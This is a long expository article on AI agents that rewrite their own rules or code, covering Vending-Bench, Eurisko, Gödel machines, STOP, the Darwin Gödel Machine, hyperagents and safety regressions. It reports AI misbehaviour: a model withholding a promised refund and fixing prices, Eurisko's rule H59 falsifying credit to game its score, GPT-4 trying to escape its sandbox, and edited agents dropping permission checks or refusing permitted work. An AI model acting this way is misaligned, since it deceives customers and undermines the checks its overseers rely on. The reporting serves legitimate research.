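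Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but reacted differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier legal threats, shortening the deadline from thirty days to one second. For about 1,300 messages in its worst run, o3-mini wrote out the names of its tools instead of using them. Models rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did after giving up and writing a story about its own despair. It eventually noticed from the date of an email that the goods had arrived after it tried to restock.

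These failures were erratic, because the same model with the same instructions made a good profit in one run and collapsed in another. They also went on much longer than a wrong answer to an exam question. A mistaken belief stayed in the agent's history and each new message built on it, although waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

### Did the agents fail because their memory was full?

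Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's context filled up with the day its sales stopped. Across the nine models, the correlation was only 0.167, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context filled.

The correlation is less informative than it looks, because it depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped 86 days before its context was full. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even that correlation wouldn't show that full contexts cause failure. An agent that writes less each day takes more days to fill its context and also gets through more days before the message limit, so both numbers rise together.

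The individual models are better evidence. Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling long before their contexts filled, so a full context can't have been necessary for failure. All the models could also accept at least 100,000 tokens, and they had to read only 30,000.

Backlund and Petersson also changed the memory size directly, giving GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history. The agents with more memory did worse. This is the closest test of the doubling question, but there were only five runs at each size. Only two of the five at 30,000 tokens made a profit, so one more success or failure would have changed the average considerably.

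The experiment also gives a reason to doubt the value of extra note space. The agents' notes already had no size limit, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of its sales and stock every day but never read one back. Doubling the storage would not have changed that run, although writing the summaries may have helped the model keep track of its business.

### Newer agents in the same business

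Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, later released a harder version called Vending-Bench 2. *AutoVend* (2026) describes it as covering a simulated year, with a variant called Arena in which several agents compete, each with its own vending machine. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned its $500 into about $8,000 on average. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had held the previous record with about $5,500.

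Opus 4.6 succeeded but had a different kind of problem. Andon Labs found that it had promised a customer a refund and deliberately not paid it, and that it had agreed prices with its competitors in Arena. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so one could argue that it was following orders. It also sometimes recognised that it was in a simulation. But it pursued money competently and consistently, which is much closer to goal-directed failure than to messaging the FBI about a $2 fee.

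### Agents that learn from their own records

An agent can also save what it did on past tasks and consult the records later. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide an agent into the model and a scaffold around it, which includes its instructions, memory and tools. Changing the scaffold is usually faster than changing the model's parameters and easier to undo. An agent that notices its new notes have made it worse can delete them.

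In a typical design, the agent saves each task together with what it did. When a new task arrives, a search program finds the most similar old ones and puts them in the context as examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong et al., 2025) found that when a new task resembles an old one, the agent's answer usually resembles the old answer too. This helps if the old answer was right, but if it was wrong, the agent can repeat the mistake and save the result, which makes the mistake more common in its memory.

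A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose an agent fails with probability *a* after reading a correct record and with probability *b* after reading a wrong one. If it saves everything and picks its examples at random, the share of wrong records settles at

e = a / (1 − b + a).

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.6, a fifth of the records end up wrong, so the agent fails twice as often as it would with perfect records. At *b* = 0.9, half the records end up wrong. If the agent always copies the mistakes it reads (*b* = 1), the records eventually become entirely wrong, because new mistakes enter the memory and none leave. The formula doesn't include the size of the memory, so an agent with twice the storage would keep twice as many records with the same proportion of errors.

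Filtering the records helps much more. In the first example, suppose a verifier lets the agent save every correct record but only a fifth of the wrong ones. The share of wrong records settles at about 2.5 per cent instead of 20, and the agent's failure rate falls from 20 to about 11 per cent. The failure rate can't fall below 10 per cent, because the agent fails that often even after reading a correct record.

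Xiong and colleagues tested filtering in real agents and found that saving records selectively and later deleting unhelpful ones raised performance by an average of 10 percentage points compared with saving everything. Deletion matters because even a correct record can mislead the agent on a task that only looks similar, or after circumstances have changed. An agent that can't tell which of its records are good can't reliably choose what to save or delete, however much storage it has.

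## Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own rules

An agent that saves records of its work changes only what it will read later. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat began planning in 1976 and developed at Stanford, could also change its own rules. Hall counted it among the programs that came closest to open-ended self-improvement before they stalled. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat describes what the program achieved and is frank about how it went wrong.

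### AM and the advantages of Lisp

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, and many heuristics, or rules of thumb, for deciding what to try next. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) gives two examples. One heuristic takes an operation on two things and applies it to two copies of the same thing, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. Another has AM look for whatever produces an extreme result. Applied to divisors, it picks out the numbers that have very few, including the primes, which have exactly two.

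AM later proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. But after about 200 discoveries, it began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), an article based on interviews with Lenat, reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10.

Lenat came to believe that the programming language explained both AM's success and its decline. AM defined each concept by a short test written in Lisp, a language closely related to mathematics. The test for a set of sets, for example, checked that something was a set and that each of its members was a set. Changing "set" to "list" in both places gave a test for a list of lists, also a sensible concept. So small changes to the code often produced useful mathematics. But as AM built new concepts out of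 old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and similar changes worked much less often.

Lenat had expected that a program could invent heuristics in the same way. But the conditions for using a heuristic and the actions it called for could each take more than a page of Lisp, and changing them almost always produced rules that were useless or "worse than useless". A bad rule also does more damage than a bad concept, because the program may follow it many times before anyone notices.

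A change is more likely to break a long piece of code than a short one. Suppose a changed line has a 95 per cent chance of still fitting with each of the other lines. It would fit with both other lines in a three-line piece 90 per cent of the time, but with all 59 others in a 60-line piece only 5 per cent of the time. Over six years, Lenat broke his heuristics into smaller pieces, reducing their average length from 60 lines to 3. Changes then began to produce good rules again.

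### How Eurisko worked

Eurisko stored each concept as a unit, a named record divided into slots. One unit described an energy gun in a war game, with slots for the type of weapon, how it attacked and how much it was worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Heuristics were units too, so one heuristic could modify another. A heuristic had separate slots for a quick test of whether it might be relevant, a slower test of whether it was, and various kinds of action, rather than one long condition. Eurisko also recorded how useful each unit had been to the program, including how much computing time it had wasted.

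The program ran three nested loops, and each selected something, worked on it and reviewed the result. The outer loop chose a topic, such as games or number theory. The middle loop chose the most promising task on that topic's list, such as finding examples of a concept. The inner loop ran the heuristics that seemed relevant to the task. If a task failed, Eurisko usually put it back on the list, along with new tasks that might help it succeed next time.

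This could lead to sensible self-correction. Eurisko once tried to generalise a successful heuristic, H12, by replacing an AND with an OR in its quick test. The new version passed the test more often but was relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake. Most of these would be too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. It permanently kept a rule against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and a variant of one other rule.

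### Winning fleets and new circuits

Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller, in which players spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships. Each ship involved about 50 design choices. Lenat entered the game's rules and concepts as 146 units and gave the program a conventional fleet to start from. Eurisko simulated battles, looked for differences between the winning and losing fleets, and turned them into design rules that it tested in more battles. For example, it lowered the worth of energy guns from 500 to 100 after finding that ships could carry enough armour to be safe from them.

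Most players at the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, it at first lost about three ships for every one it sank, but after four exchanges of fire it had 46 ships left and its opponent had one. The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that was almost impossible to hit. Eurisko had found this design by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a losing fleet.

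Eurisko won in 1981, and won again in 1982 with a very different fleet after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko won by finding loopholes in the game rather than principles of naval warfare. When a ship's crew was hit, the rules reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Human players could find similar ideas, since a less extreme version of the same fleet came second in 1981.

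The fleet work used 1,300 hours of computing time on Xerox personal computers and, by Johnson's account, about 10,000 simulated battles. After about every 12 hours of running, Lenat removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 per cent, adding that neither could have won alone. The split is only his impression, but it makes the tournament poor evidence for what Eurisko could do unsupervised.

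Lenat also used Eurisko to design three-dimensional computer chips, which took about ten times as much computing as designing the fleets. It found a simple device that performed two logical operations at once. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. People steered this search too. James Gibbons, a Stanford chip expert, decided early on that the program was working at too detailed a level, and the team gave it different building blocks. Johnson also mentions a less practical discovery, a memory cell that would work best on the surface of a Möbius strip, a loop with a half-twist.

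Results in mathematics were more modest. In about 500 hours, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 seemed interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought that centuries of work by mathematicians might have left little for the program to find.

### Rule H59 and the protected layer

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, and it soon had a worth of 999, close to the maximum. Lenat couldn't see why. He eventually found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it got credit for work that other rules had done.

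Eurisko used the worth score to verify its own heuristics, and it kept the ones that scored well. H59 scored well by falsifying the records on which the score depended, which was an easy way to get a high score. The failure was consistent rather than erratic, so it is closer to goal-directed failure, although H59 was only a short rule with no plan.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, because the rules could change all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally put a small layer of code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it. This can stop a rule from rewriting the code that checks it, but the checks still have to measure the right thing. If the protected code rewarded rules for the number of conjectures they made, for instance, a rule that produced thousands of trivial ones would do well.

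Eurisko wrote another heuristic to eliminate all machine-written heuristics because they were terrible. The rule applied to itself, and luckily it was one of the first rules deleted. If Eurisko had worked through its rules in a different order, it might have deleted years of useful work first. Johnson also reports heuristics that did little except trigger themselves again, which trapped the program in an endless loop.

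### Changing the program's own code

Lenat had stored Eurisko's control loop as units because he wanted the program to improve it. Every attempt caused bugs, which he blamed partly on Eurisko's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works. Storing the loop this way still let the program explain what it was doing and detect when it might be stuck in a loop, or when a rule's quick test was running more slowly than its full test.

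Eurisko did occasionally improve other parts of its code. Lisp has a fast test called EQ, which checks whether two items are the same object in memory, and a slower one called EQUAL, which checks whether their contents match. Eurisko made EQUAL faster by having it run EQ first, and the speedup exposed a flaw in its version of Lisp. But when Eurisko replaced EQUAL with EQ elsewhere in its own code, most of the changes introduced bugs, because two separate lists with the same contents pass EQUAL but fail EQ.

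The same investigation led Eurisko to the concept of atoms, the basic symbols from which Lisp programs are built. It then began overwriting parts of the atoms, which wrecked the system it was running on, and Lenat had trouble stopping it.

Lenat concluded that the thousands of parts in a large program are in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", so a random change is much more likely to cause an error than an improvement. Eurisko succeeded at programming only when it changed functions that he had broken into units. Each slot in a unit held a short piece of code with a known format, purpose and running time, which gave Eurisko some idea of what it could safely change.

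Eurisko therefore supports the fear that a self-rewriting system will break down, but the damage depended on what it rewrote. Changes to the control loop degraded the program every time, while changes to small, well-labelled pieces often worked.

### How reliable is the account?

Almost everything known about Eurisko comes from Lenat, and other researchers had found his account of AM hard to follow. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) called AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. In a reply drafted before their article came out, Lenat (1982) agreed that reporting should be better and admitted some sloppiness. He had listed 243 rules, but the code combined some of them into large blocks, so counted that way there were only about 150. He insisted that he had described the control structure accurately, and said that a basic source of AM's power was writing and testing tiny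 Lisp programs.

Haase partly rebuilt both programs, so his *Discovery Systems* (1987) is a more independent check. He found that Lenat had helped with one of AM's most famous steps, the discovery of numbers. AM had produced collections made up of copies of one symbol, T. Lenat named these collections "Numbers", and so supplied the link between a collection of five Ts and the idea of five.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown attribute AM's eventual failure to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. This may be right, but the explanation came after the fact. In his 1983 paper, Lenat had admitted that it was circular to explain the two programs using conclusions he had drawn from them. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, later called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a "methodological failure",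 because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its results.

Such studies were difficult because Lenat had kept Eurisko's code private and later said he had no copy. After his death in 2023, the code turned up in an archive of Stanford's old computer files. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the programmer White_Flame explains that Lenat's files were behind a password while he was alive. A search for filenames mentioned in his thesis led to AM, Eurisko and files related to Traveller. Another programmer has since run Eurisko "with almost no changes" on a revived version of its original Lisp system.

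The recovery shows that Eurisko was a real, working program. To confirm the tournament story, someone would have to do more, such as run the program from its original starting fleet without Lenat's daily corrections and see whether it produced anything like the winning design. The files came from Stanford, but Lenat did the fleet work on Xerox machines, so the archive might not contain the exact version that won.

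### Would more computing time have helped?

Computing power was a constraint at the time. Lenat listed a shortage of machine cycles among the reasons nobody had been able to study heuristics by experiment before. AM's computer had only 256k words of main memory, and Lisp took up 140k of them, according to a passage from his thesis that white-flame quotes in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*.

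For chip design, extra time would probably have helped. If one candidate in 500 is interesting, a program that examines twice as many should find about twice as many interesting devices, at least until it has found the easy ones. AM would have lost much of this benefit because its success rate fell from 62.5 to 10 per cent, so each good concept took more than six times as many attempts. AM would have needed over two and a half doublings of speed just to keep finding good concepts at its original rate, even if the longer definitions took no more time to process.

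Raw speed could help even less with designing the fleets. Each ship involved 50 choices with about ten options each, which gives about 10^50 possible designs. Eurisko could search this space only because its rules excluded most of it. Lenat saw the same thing when he used Eurisko to simulate biological evolution, where mutations guided by heuristics led to rapid progress and random ones to almost none.

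A faster Eurisko would also have given Lenat more rules to check each morning. He thought the program would eventually have corrected some of the flawed design rules he removed, but only after wasting a huge amount of time. Simulated battles tested a fleet fairly clearly, so running more of them could expose a bad design. It was harder to test whether a heuristic was useful, and with more running time H59 would have had more discoveries to put its name on.

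Some of the limits had nothing to do with speed. Haase found that the heuristic behind AM's discovery of numbers recognised only a few simple patterns in lists, and that its own results had too little structure for it to use again. The heuristic therefore worked only once, and could not have taken AM any further however long the program ran. Eurisko could change its heuristics, but according to LessWrong's entry on the program, people still had to enter many concepts and starting rules for each new subject. In his next project, Cyc, Lenat tried to supply that knowledge by building a database of millions of common-sense facts.

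## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

Eurisko judged changes to its rules by a worth score, which rule H59 inflated. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a stricter design, a machine that would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. Nobody has built a practical version. The agents that now rewrite their own code rely on tests instead, which can give the wrong answer about whether a change helps.

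### Changes that come with a proof

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be poor, and a program that searches for proofs. *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) explains that the software also contains axioms, which are statements about its hardware, its own code and its environment that the machine takes as true. A utility function defines what the machine should maximise. The searcher looks for a program paired with a proof that running it would raise the expected utility. When the searcher finds such a pair, the machine runs the program, which may rewrite any part of the code or delete the searcher.

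The proof must show that making this change now is better than continuing to look for another. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best possible, so the machine can't get stuck on a small improvement that blocks a larger one. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery* (2007) goes further and claims that if no rewrite is provably useful, humans won't find one either. But people often adopt useful changes without proving anything about them. The 2003 paper is more careful, adding the condition that the benefit must be "provable at all".

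It is almost never possible to prove that a change to a modern AI system will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent that gets a new tool for running tests. A tool that helps the agent in one set-up may confuse it in another. A proof would need axioms that describe how the language model will react to the tool, and those reactions depend on billions of parameters that nobody knows how to summarise.

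The search would also take too long. Suppose the shortest program that produces a useful proof is 100 bits long. There are about 10^30 programs of that length, and a machine checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Doubling its speed would let it search programs just one bit longer in the same time. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible version as elusive until capable language-model agents arrived, but those agents work without the proof.

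### Testing instead of proof

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to improve its own scaffold, the code that calls the model. The starting scaffold, called an improver, takes a program and a way of scoring it, prompts the model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is also a program, so STOP can run it on its own code.

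This requires a score for improvers. With *n* practice tasks, the score of an improver *I* is

û(I) = (1/n) × (u(I(s₁)) + … + u(I(sₙ))),

where *s* is a starting solution to a task, *I(s)* is the improver's new version of it, and *u* is that version's score. An improver does well if the programs it improves do well. This is an indirect measure, because an improver that is good at a practice task isn't necessarily good at improving improvers.

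The main practice task was a puzzle about strings of ten 0s and 1s. Each string has a label that depends on whether the number of 1s in certain unknown positions is odd or even, and some of the labels are wrong. The program has to predict the true labels of new strings. Average accuracy on fresh puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement when the model was GPT-4. It fell with GPT-3.5, which had started slightly ahead (65 per cent against 61), and fell more slowly with Mixtral, an open model.

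GPT-3.5 usually proposed reasonable changes but implemented them badly. Some of its improvers randomly replaced text in a small share of lines. Long programs break more easily than short ones, as Lenat had found with Eurisko's rules. A change like this could therefore leave a short practice solution working but break the improver in the next round. Other improvers returned the program they received unchanged, which ended any progress.

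These observed faults make the difference between the models believable, but the evidence for that difference is thin. The GPT-4 result is an average of five runs on one kind of puzzle, and three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs did improve by at least 3 per cent. The three models also differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show how capable a model must be before the loop starts to help. The evidence that GPT-4's improvements were real is stronger. Zelikman and colleagues tested one of its more successful improvers on five new tasks, and it beat the starting improver on all of them. The gains ranged from 1.5 percentage points on an assignment problem to 54 on a set of logic problems.

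GPT-4 was also more likely to remove a safeguard. The researchers ran the generated code in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can do, and had each model write 10,000 improvements to the improver. GPT-4 tried to run code outside the sandbox in 0.42 per cent of them and GPT-3.5 in 0.12 per cent. A warning in the code did not reduce either figure. In comments beside these changes, GPT-4 gave reasons such as efficiency.

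The scoring program also had a flaw. It gave an "accuracy" of over 1,000 per cent to some solutions that returned their predictions in an unexpected format, probably because it compared every prediction with every answer. With 30 test strings, that makes 900 comparisons. About 450 of them would match by chance, and dividing 450 by 30 gives 1,500 per cent. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring solution would keep one with this error.

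### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

STOP kept one improver at a time, so one bad round could spoil later rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) kept every working version in an archive and could return to any of them. It began with a single coding agent, made up of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. DGM changed only the code around the model, including the agent's tools and instructions, and left the model's parameters fixed.

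1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working descendants.
2. It picks one of the tasks that the parent failed, usually at random. On SWE-bench it sometimes substitutes a goal written by the designers, such as fixing the cases where the agent submits no changes at all.
3. A reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's log of the failed task, including the results of hidden tests, and proposes a general improvement to the agent.
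4. The parent carries out the proposal by editing a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
5. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it does well enough it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt 200.
6. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The chance of picking a parent is proportional to

1 / ((1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × (1 + c)),

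where *s* is its score as a fraction and *c* is its number of children. A childless agent with a score of 50 per cent is about ten times as likely to become a parent as a childless agent with 20 per cent. Once the stronger agent has nine children, the two are about equally likely. The system therefore mostly works on its best agents, but it never completely abandons a weak one.

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems used in the "Hot Mess" study. They also ran two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made all the edits, instead of the improved agents. The other kept no archive, and each working child replaced its parent.

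| Version | Starting score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 20% | 50% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 20% | 39% |
| No archive | 20% | 23.3% |

On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the full DGM's score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Its best agents could view part of a file instead of all of it and replace a specific piece of text instead of rewriting the file. They also made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best one. This takes more inference compute per task, which accounts for some of the gain.

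Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents, at rounds 4 and 56. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

The DGM's new code also worked with another model and on another set of problems. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older model, the final agent solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench problems it attempted, while the original agent solved 19 per cent. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original's score.

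The DGM's score also sometimes improved without the agent doing the task. Each SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The final agent was about as good as the best open agents designed by hand, but not as good as the best closed ones. Researchers have since tried to improve the search in several successors. Ren and colleagues describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates how promising an agent is from how well all its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a problem.

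### Could selection alone explain the rise?

The DGM's rise from 20 to 50 per cent suggests an agent that studies its failures, fixes their causes and gets better at doing so. Rong He (2026) tested this in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, using the DGM's public logs, which cover the full DGM and the two reduced versions on both benchmarks. The system randomly chose the failed task that prompted each edit, so the parent's other failed tasks make a fair comparison. If edits fix the failures that prompted them, they should repair the chosen task more often than the others.

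The edits did not repair the chosen tasks more often than the parent's other failures. The repair rates were 8.3 per cent and 11.6 per cent respectively, a gap that chance could easily explain. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the chosen task, while 16.4 would be expected to do so if the choice had made no difference. The test had about an 89 per cent chance of detecting a real advantage of 8 percentage points, so it could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one.

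The DGM's design helps explain this. It instructs o1 to propose an improvement that isn't specific to the failed task, and the agent that makes the edit never sees the failure. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures led to the same sensible proposal, to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. An edit that helps equally with every failed task would look untargeted in this test, so the result doesn't mean that the edits were useless.

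But most edits did not help much. A typical edit in the full SWE-bench run repaired about 7 tasks and broke about 6, out of 58. Over 39 edits, the average gain was 1.1 percentage points. The individual changes varied much more, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. Some of this was noise, because the same agent can get a different score when it repeats a test. Rong He estimated the noise at 3.3 points from the run without an archive, which leaves a real spread of

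√(7.2² − 3.3²) ≈ 6.4 points.

A system can improve a lot by selecting from edits like these, even if their average effect is zero. If the effects follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the best of ten edits gains about 10 points on average, or 1.54 standard deviations.

| Edits to the same parent | Average gain from the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
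| 2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 12.0 |
| 40 | 13.8 |
| 80 | 15.5 |

Doubling the number of edits from 10 to 20 adds only about 2 points, and the next doubling adds slightly less. Editing the best agent again is much more efficient. Three rounds of ten edits, each starting from the best agent of the previous round, would gain about 30 points, while thirty edits to the original agent would gain about 13. The DGM's score also rose by 30 points in total, from 20 to 50 per cent. About half of its attempts produced a working agent, so thirty working edits would take about 60 attempts, compared with the 80 that the DGM made.

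This calculation is too generous in some ways, because it assumes that gains add up, that the spread stays the same as agents improve, and that measurement is perfect. If the system picks the agent with the best noisy score, the real gain from ten edits falls to about 9 points. The DGM also doesn't work in rounds, so Rong He simulated its actual rules for choosing parents and filling the archive, using edits with an average effect of zero. The median highest score across the simulated runs was 51 per cent, almost exactly the real result. For the version in which the original agent made every edit, the median was 44 per cent and the real result was 39 per cent.

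The simulation took its spread, noise and failure rates from the same runs it was meant to explain, so it shows only that selection could have produced the rise, as the paper says. The simulation of the version without an archive also matches well (24 per cent against 23.3), but this is weaker evidence because that simulation assumed the edits had no real effect.

The simulated DGM runs also varied widely, with 90 per cent of them reaching between 37 and 65 per cent. The 50 and 39 per cent in the original comparison each came from a single run, so luck could account for the difference. The SWE-bench comparison alone can't show that agents that edit themselves do better than agents with a fixed editor.

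The logs show a clearer advantage for self-editing. On SWE-bench, 49 per cent of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33 per cent when the original agent made every edit. On Polyglot, the figures were 75 and 23 per cent. The original agent's success rate on SWE-bench also fell as the agents it edited changed, from 42 per cent in the first half of the run to 23 per cent in the second. Better agents did not make better edits, as far as the logs show, but self-editing gave the system more working agents to choose from.

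Selection therefore explains most of the rise in this account, but it still needs good enough edits to choose from. Even an average effect of zero is hard to achieve when changing a program. When Lenat let Eurisko change its control loop, the changes caused bugs every time. If the DGM's edits had varied half as much, the best of ten would have gained half as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced working agents about half the time, and some were much better than their parents. The tests identified these better agents, and the archive kept them for further edits.

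### Fixing one problem and breaking others

Rong He also tested whether a model can fix a particular failure when shown it directly. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered reasoning questions by following a short set of instructions. After a wrong answer, it received the question and the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions. The new instructions fixed that failure 52 per cent of the time and other failures 27 per cent of the time, so the edits were targeted at the failure the model was shown.

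Overall, however, the new instructions lowered the score by an average of 19 percentage points and made 31 per cent of the previously correct answers wrong. More than half of these new errors came from the answer's length or format, often because the model had rewritten the line that asked for short reasoning and specified how to present the answer. One rewrite copied the answer to the failed question into the instructions.

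Edits helped when there was an obvious fault to remove. In another version, the instructions contained planted errors, such as a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, and edits raised the score by an average of 5.4 points. In a second study, the program added the formatting rules itself, where the model could not change them, and edits to the sound instructions lowered the score by a point or less on new questions. The two studies differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a self-editing system can avoid some damage if it cannot change the parts that everything else depends on.

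The paper has clear limits. It has a single author, and its DGM results come from six runs of one system in which the same two models proposed and made the edits. The average gain of 1.1 points comes from only 39 edits, and the DGM tested each agent once, so the split between noise and real effects is uncertain. The controlled experiments used models with about 4 billion parameters, much weaker than those behind current coding agents. A more capable model that sees its own failures might aim its edits better and break less.

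### Editing the improvement procedure

The DGM could change its coding tools, but it could not change the procedure that turned failures into proposals. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can edit the whole program, including itself. The researchers wanted a method that would work outside coding, where getting better at a task, such as writing poetry, doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code.

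Hyperagents improved from 14 to 34 per cent on the Polyglot training tasks, about as much as the DGM had. They did better at predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper and at writing the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The table gives the median results of five runs on tasks the agents had not trained on.

| System | Paper review | Robot training |
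|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.06 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted to the task by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.12 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The zeros in paper review exaggerate the improvement. The initial agent scored zero because it didn't give its answer in the required format, not because the model lacked any knowledge of papers. If acceptances and rejections are about equally common, an agent that guessed in the right format would score about 0.5. Hyperagents also did slightly better than the DGM that people had adapted by hand, but the difference could be due to chance.

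Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improved meta agents could improve something new. They gave hyperagents that had trained on papers and robots 50 rounds to produce an agent that could grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The median gain was zero with the original meta agent and 0.62 with an experienced meta agent working on the original task agent. Transferring only the experienced task agent gave 0.10. So almost all of what carried over was the procedure for making improvements.

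The improved meta agents had built themselves a record of past scores and a memory for plans and explanations. In one entry, an agent noted that an earlier edit had made the paper reviewer accept 94 per cent of papers, and that the reviewer's accuracy had fallen to 52 per cent. The next edit made the criteria stricter. That edit at least seems aimed at a known fault, though nobody has applied Rong He's test to these runs.

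Experience mostly helped the meta agents improve faster. The initial grader had the same formatting problem, so fixing it was an easy first step that raised the score a lot. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.61 after 200 rounds, compared with 0.64 for those with experience, and the difference was not statistically significant. The gain was also much smaller when the system started with a competent grader that people had already built. Its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent.

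In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not change the tests or the rules for choosing parents, a restriction similar to Eurisko's protected layer. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers surveyed in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) also studied systems that improve against a fixed outside standard. Self-improvement was strongest where the verifier was strongest, for example in code and mathematics, and weakest where the only check was the model's own assessment of its work.

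### Programs that passed their tests and later became unsafe

A strong verifier can still become outdated. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, a different group, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), studied agents that must check whether they have permission before they act. Language models repeatedly edited the agents' code to make it more efficient or easier to maintain, and tests checked whether each version still respected permissions and completed all the permitted work.

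Checking permission before every action is slow, so an optimised program might save the result and check again only when the user's access token, a digital pass, gets a new version number. This is safe as long as every change in permission also changes that number. Suppose the service later lets one person delegate permission to another. If the first person loses access, the second should lose it too, but the version number on the second person's token stays the same. The optimised program then keeps acting without permission, while the original would stop because it checks every time.

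The researchers introduced changes of this kind after four rounds of editing, in 72 separate histories. Until then, every version in use had passed the full set of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol edited the programs in 24 histories, and the current program became unsafe in 22 of them. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to refuse some permitted work. Those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct, as did all the original, unoptimised programs.

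A program with this fault ignores the same kind of withdrawn permission every time, so these failures were consistent rather than erratic. They were a form of delayed degradation, because the edit removed a check that seemed unnecessary and the loss of safety appeared only when the outside world changed.

An archive gives the system other programs to fall back on, but each program's stored score comes from the tests that existed when the system evaluated it. In 48 further histories, the researchers combined their tests with parts of the DGM and of OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving code. When selection relied on old scores, it kept an unsafe program in 22 of the 48 histories, all with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor, even though each of those 22 archives contained a correct program. The unsafe programs still ranked first after 100 edits.

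| How the system chose its program | Edits | Unsafe on the original suite | Unsafe on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 60 | 22 of 48 | 25 of 48 |
| Refreshed scores | 60 | 0 | 3 |
| Old scores | 100 | 22 | 24 |
| Current tests applied to the stored programs | 100 | 0 | 6 |

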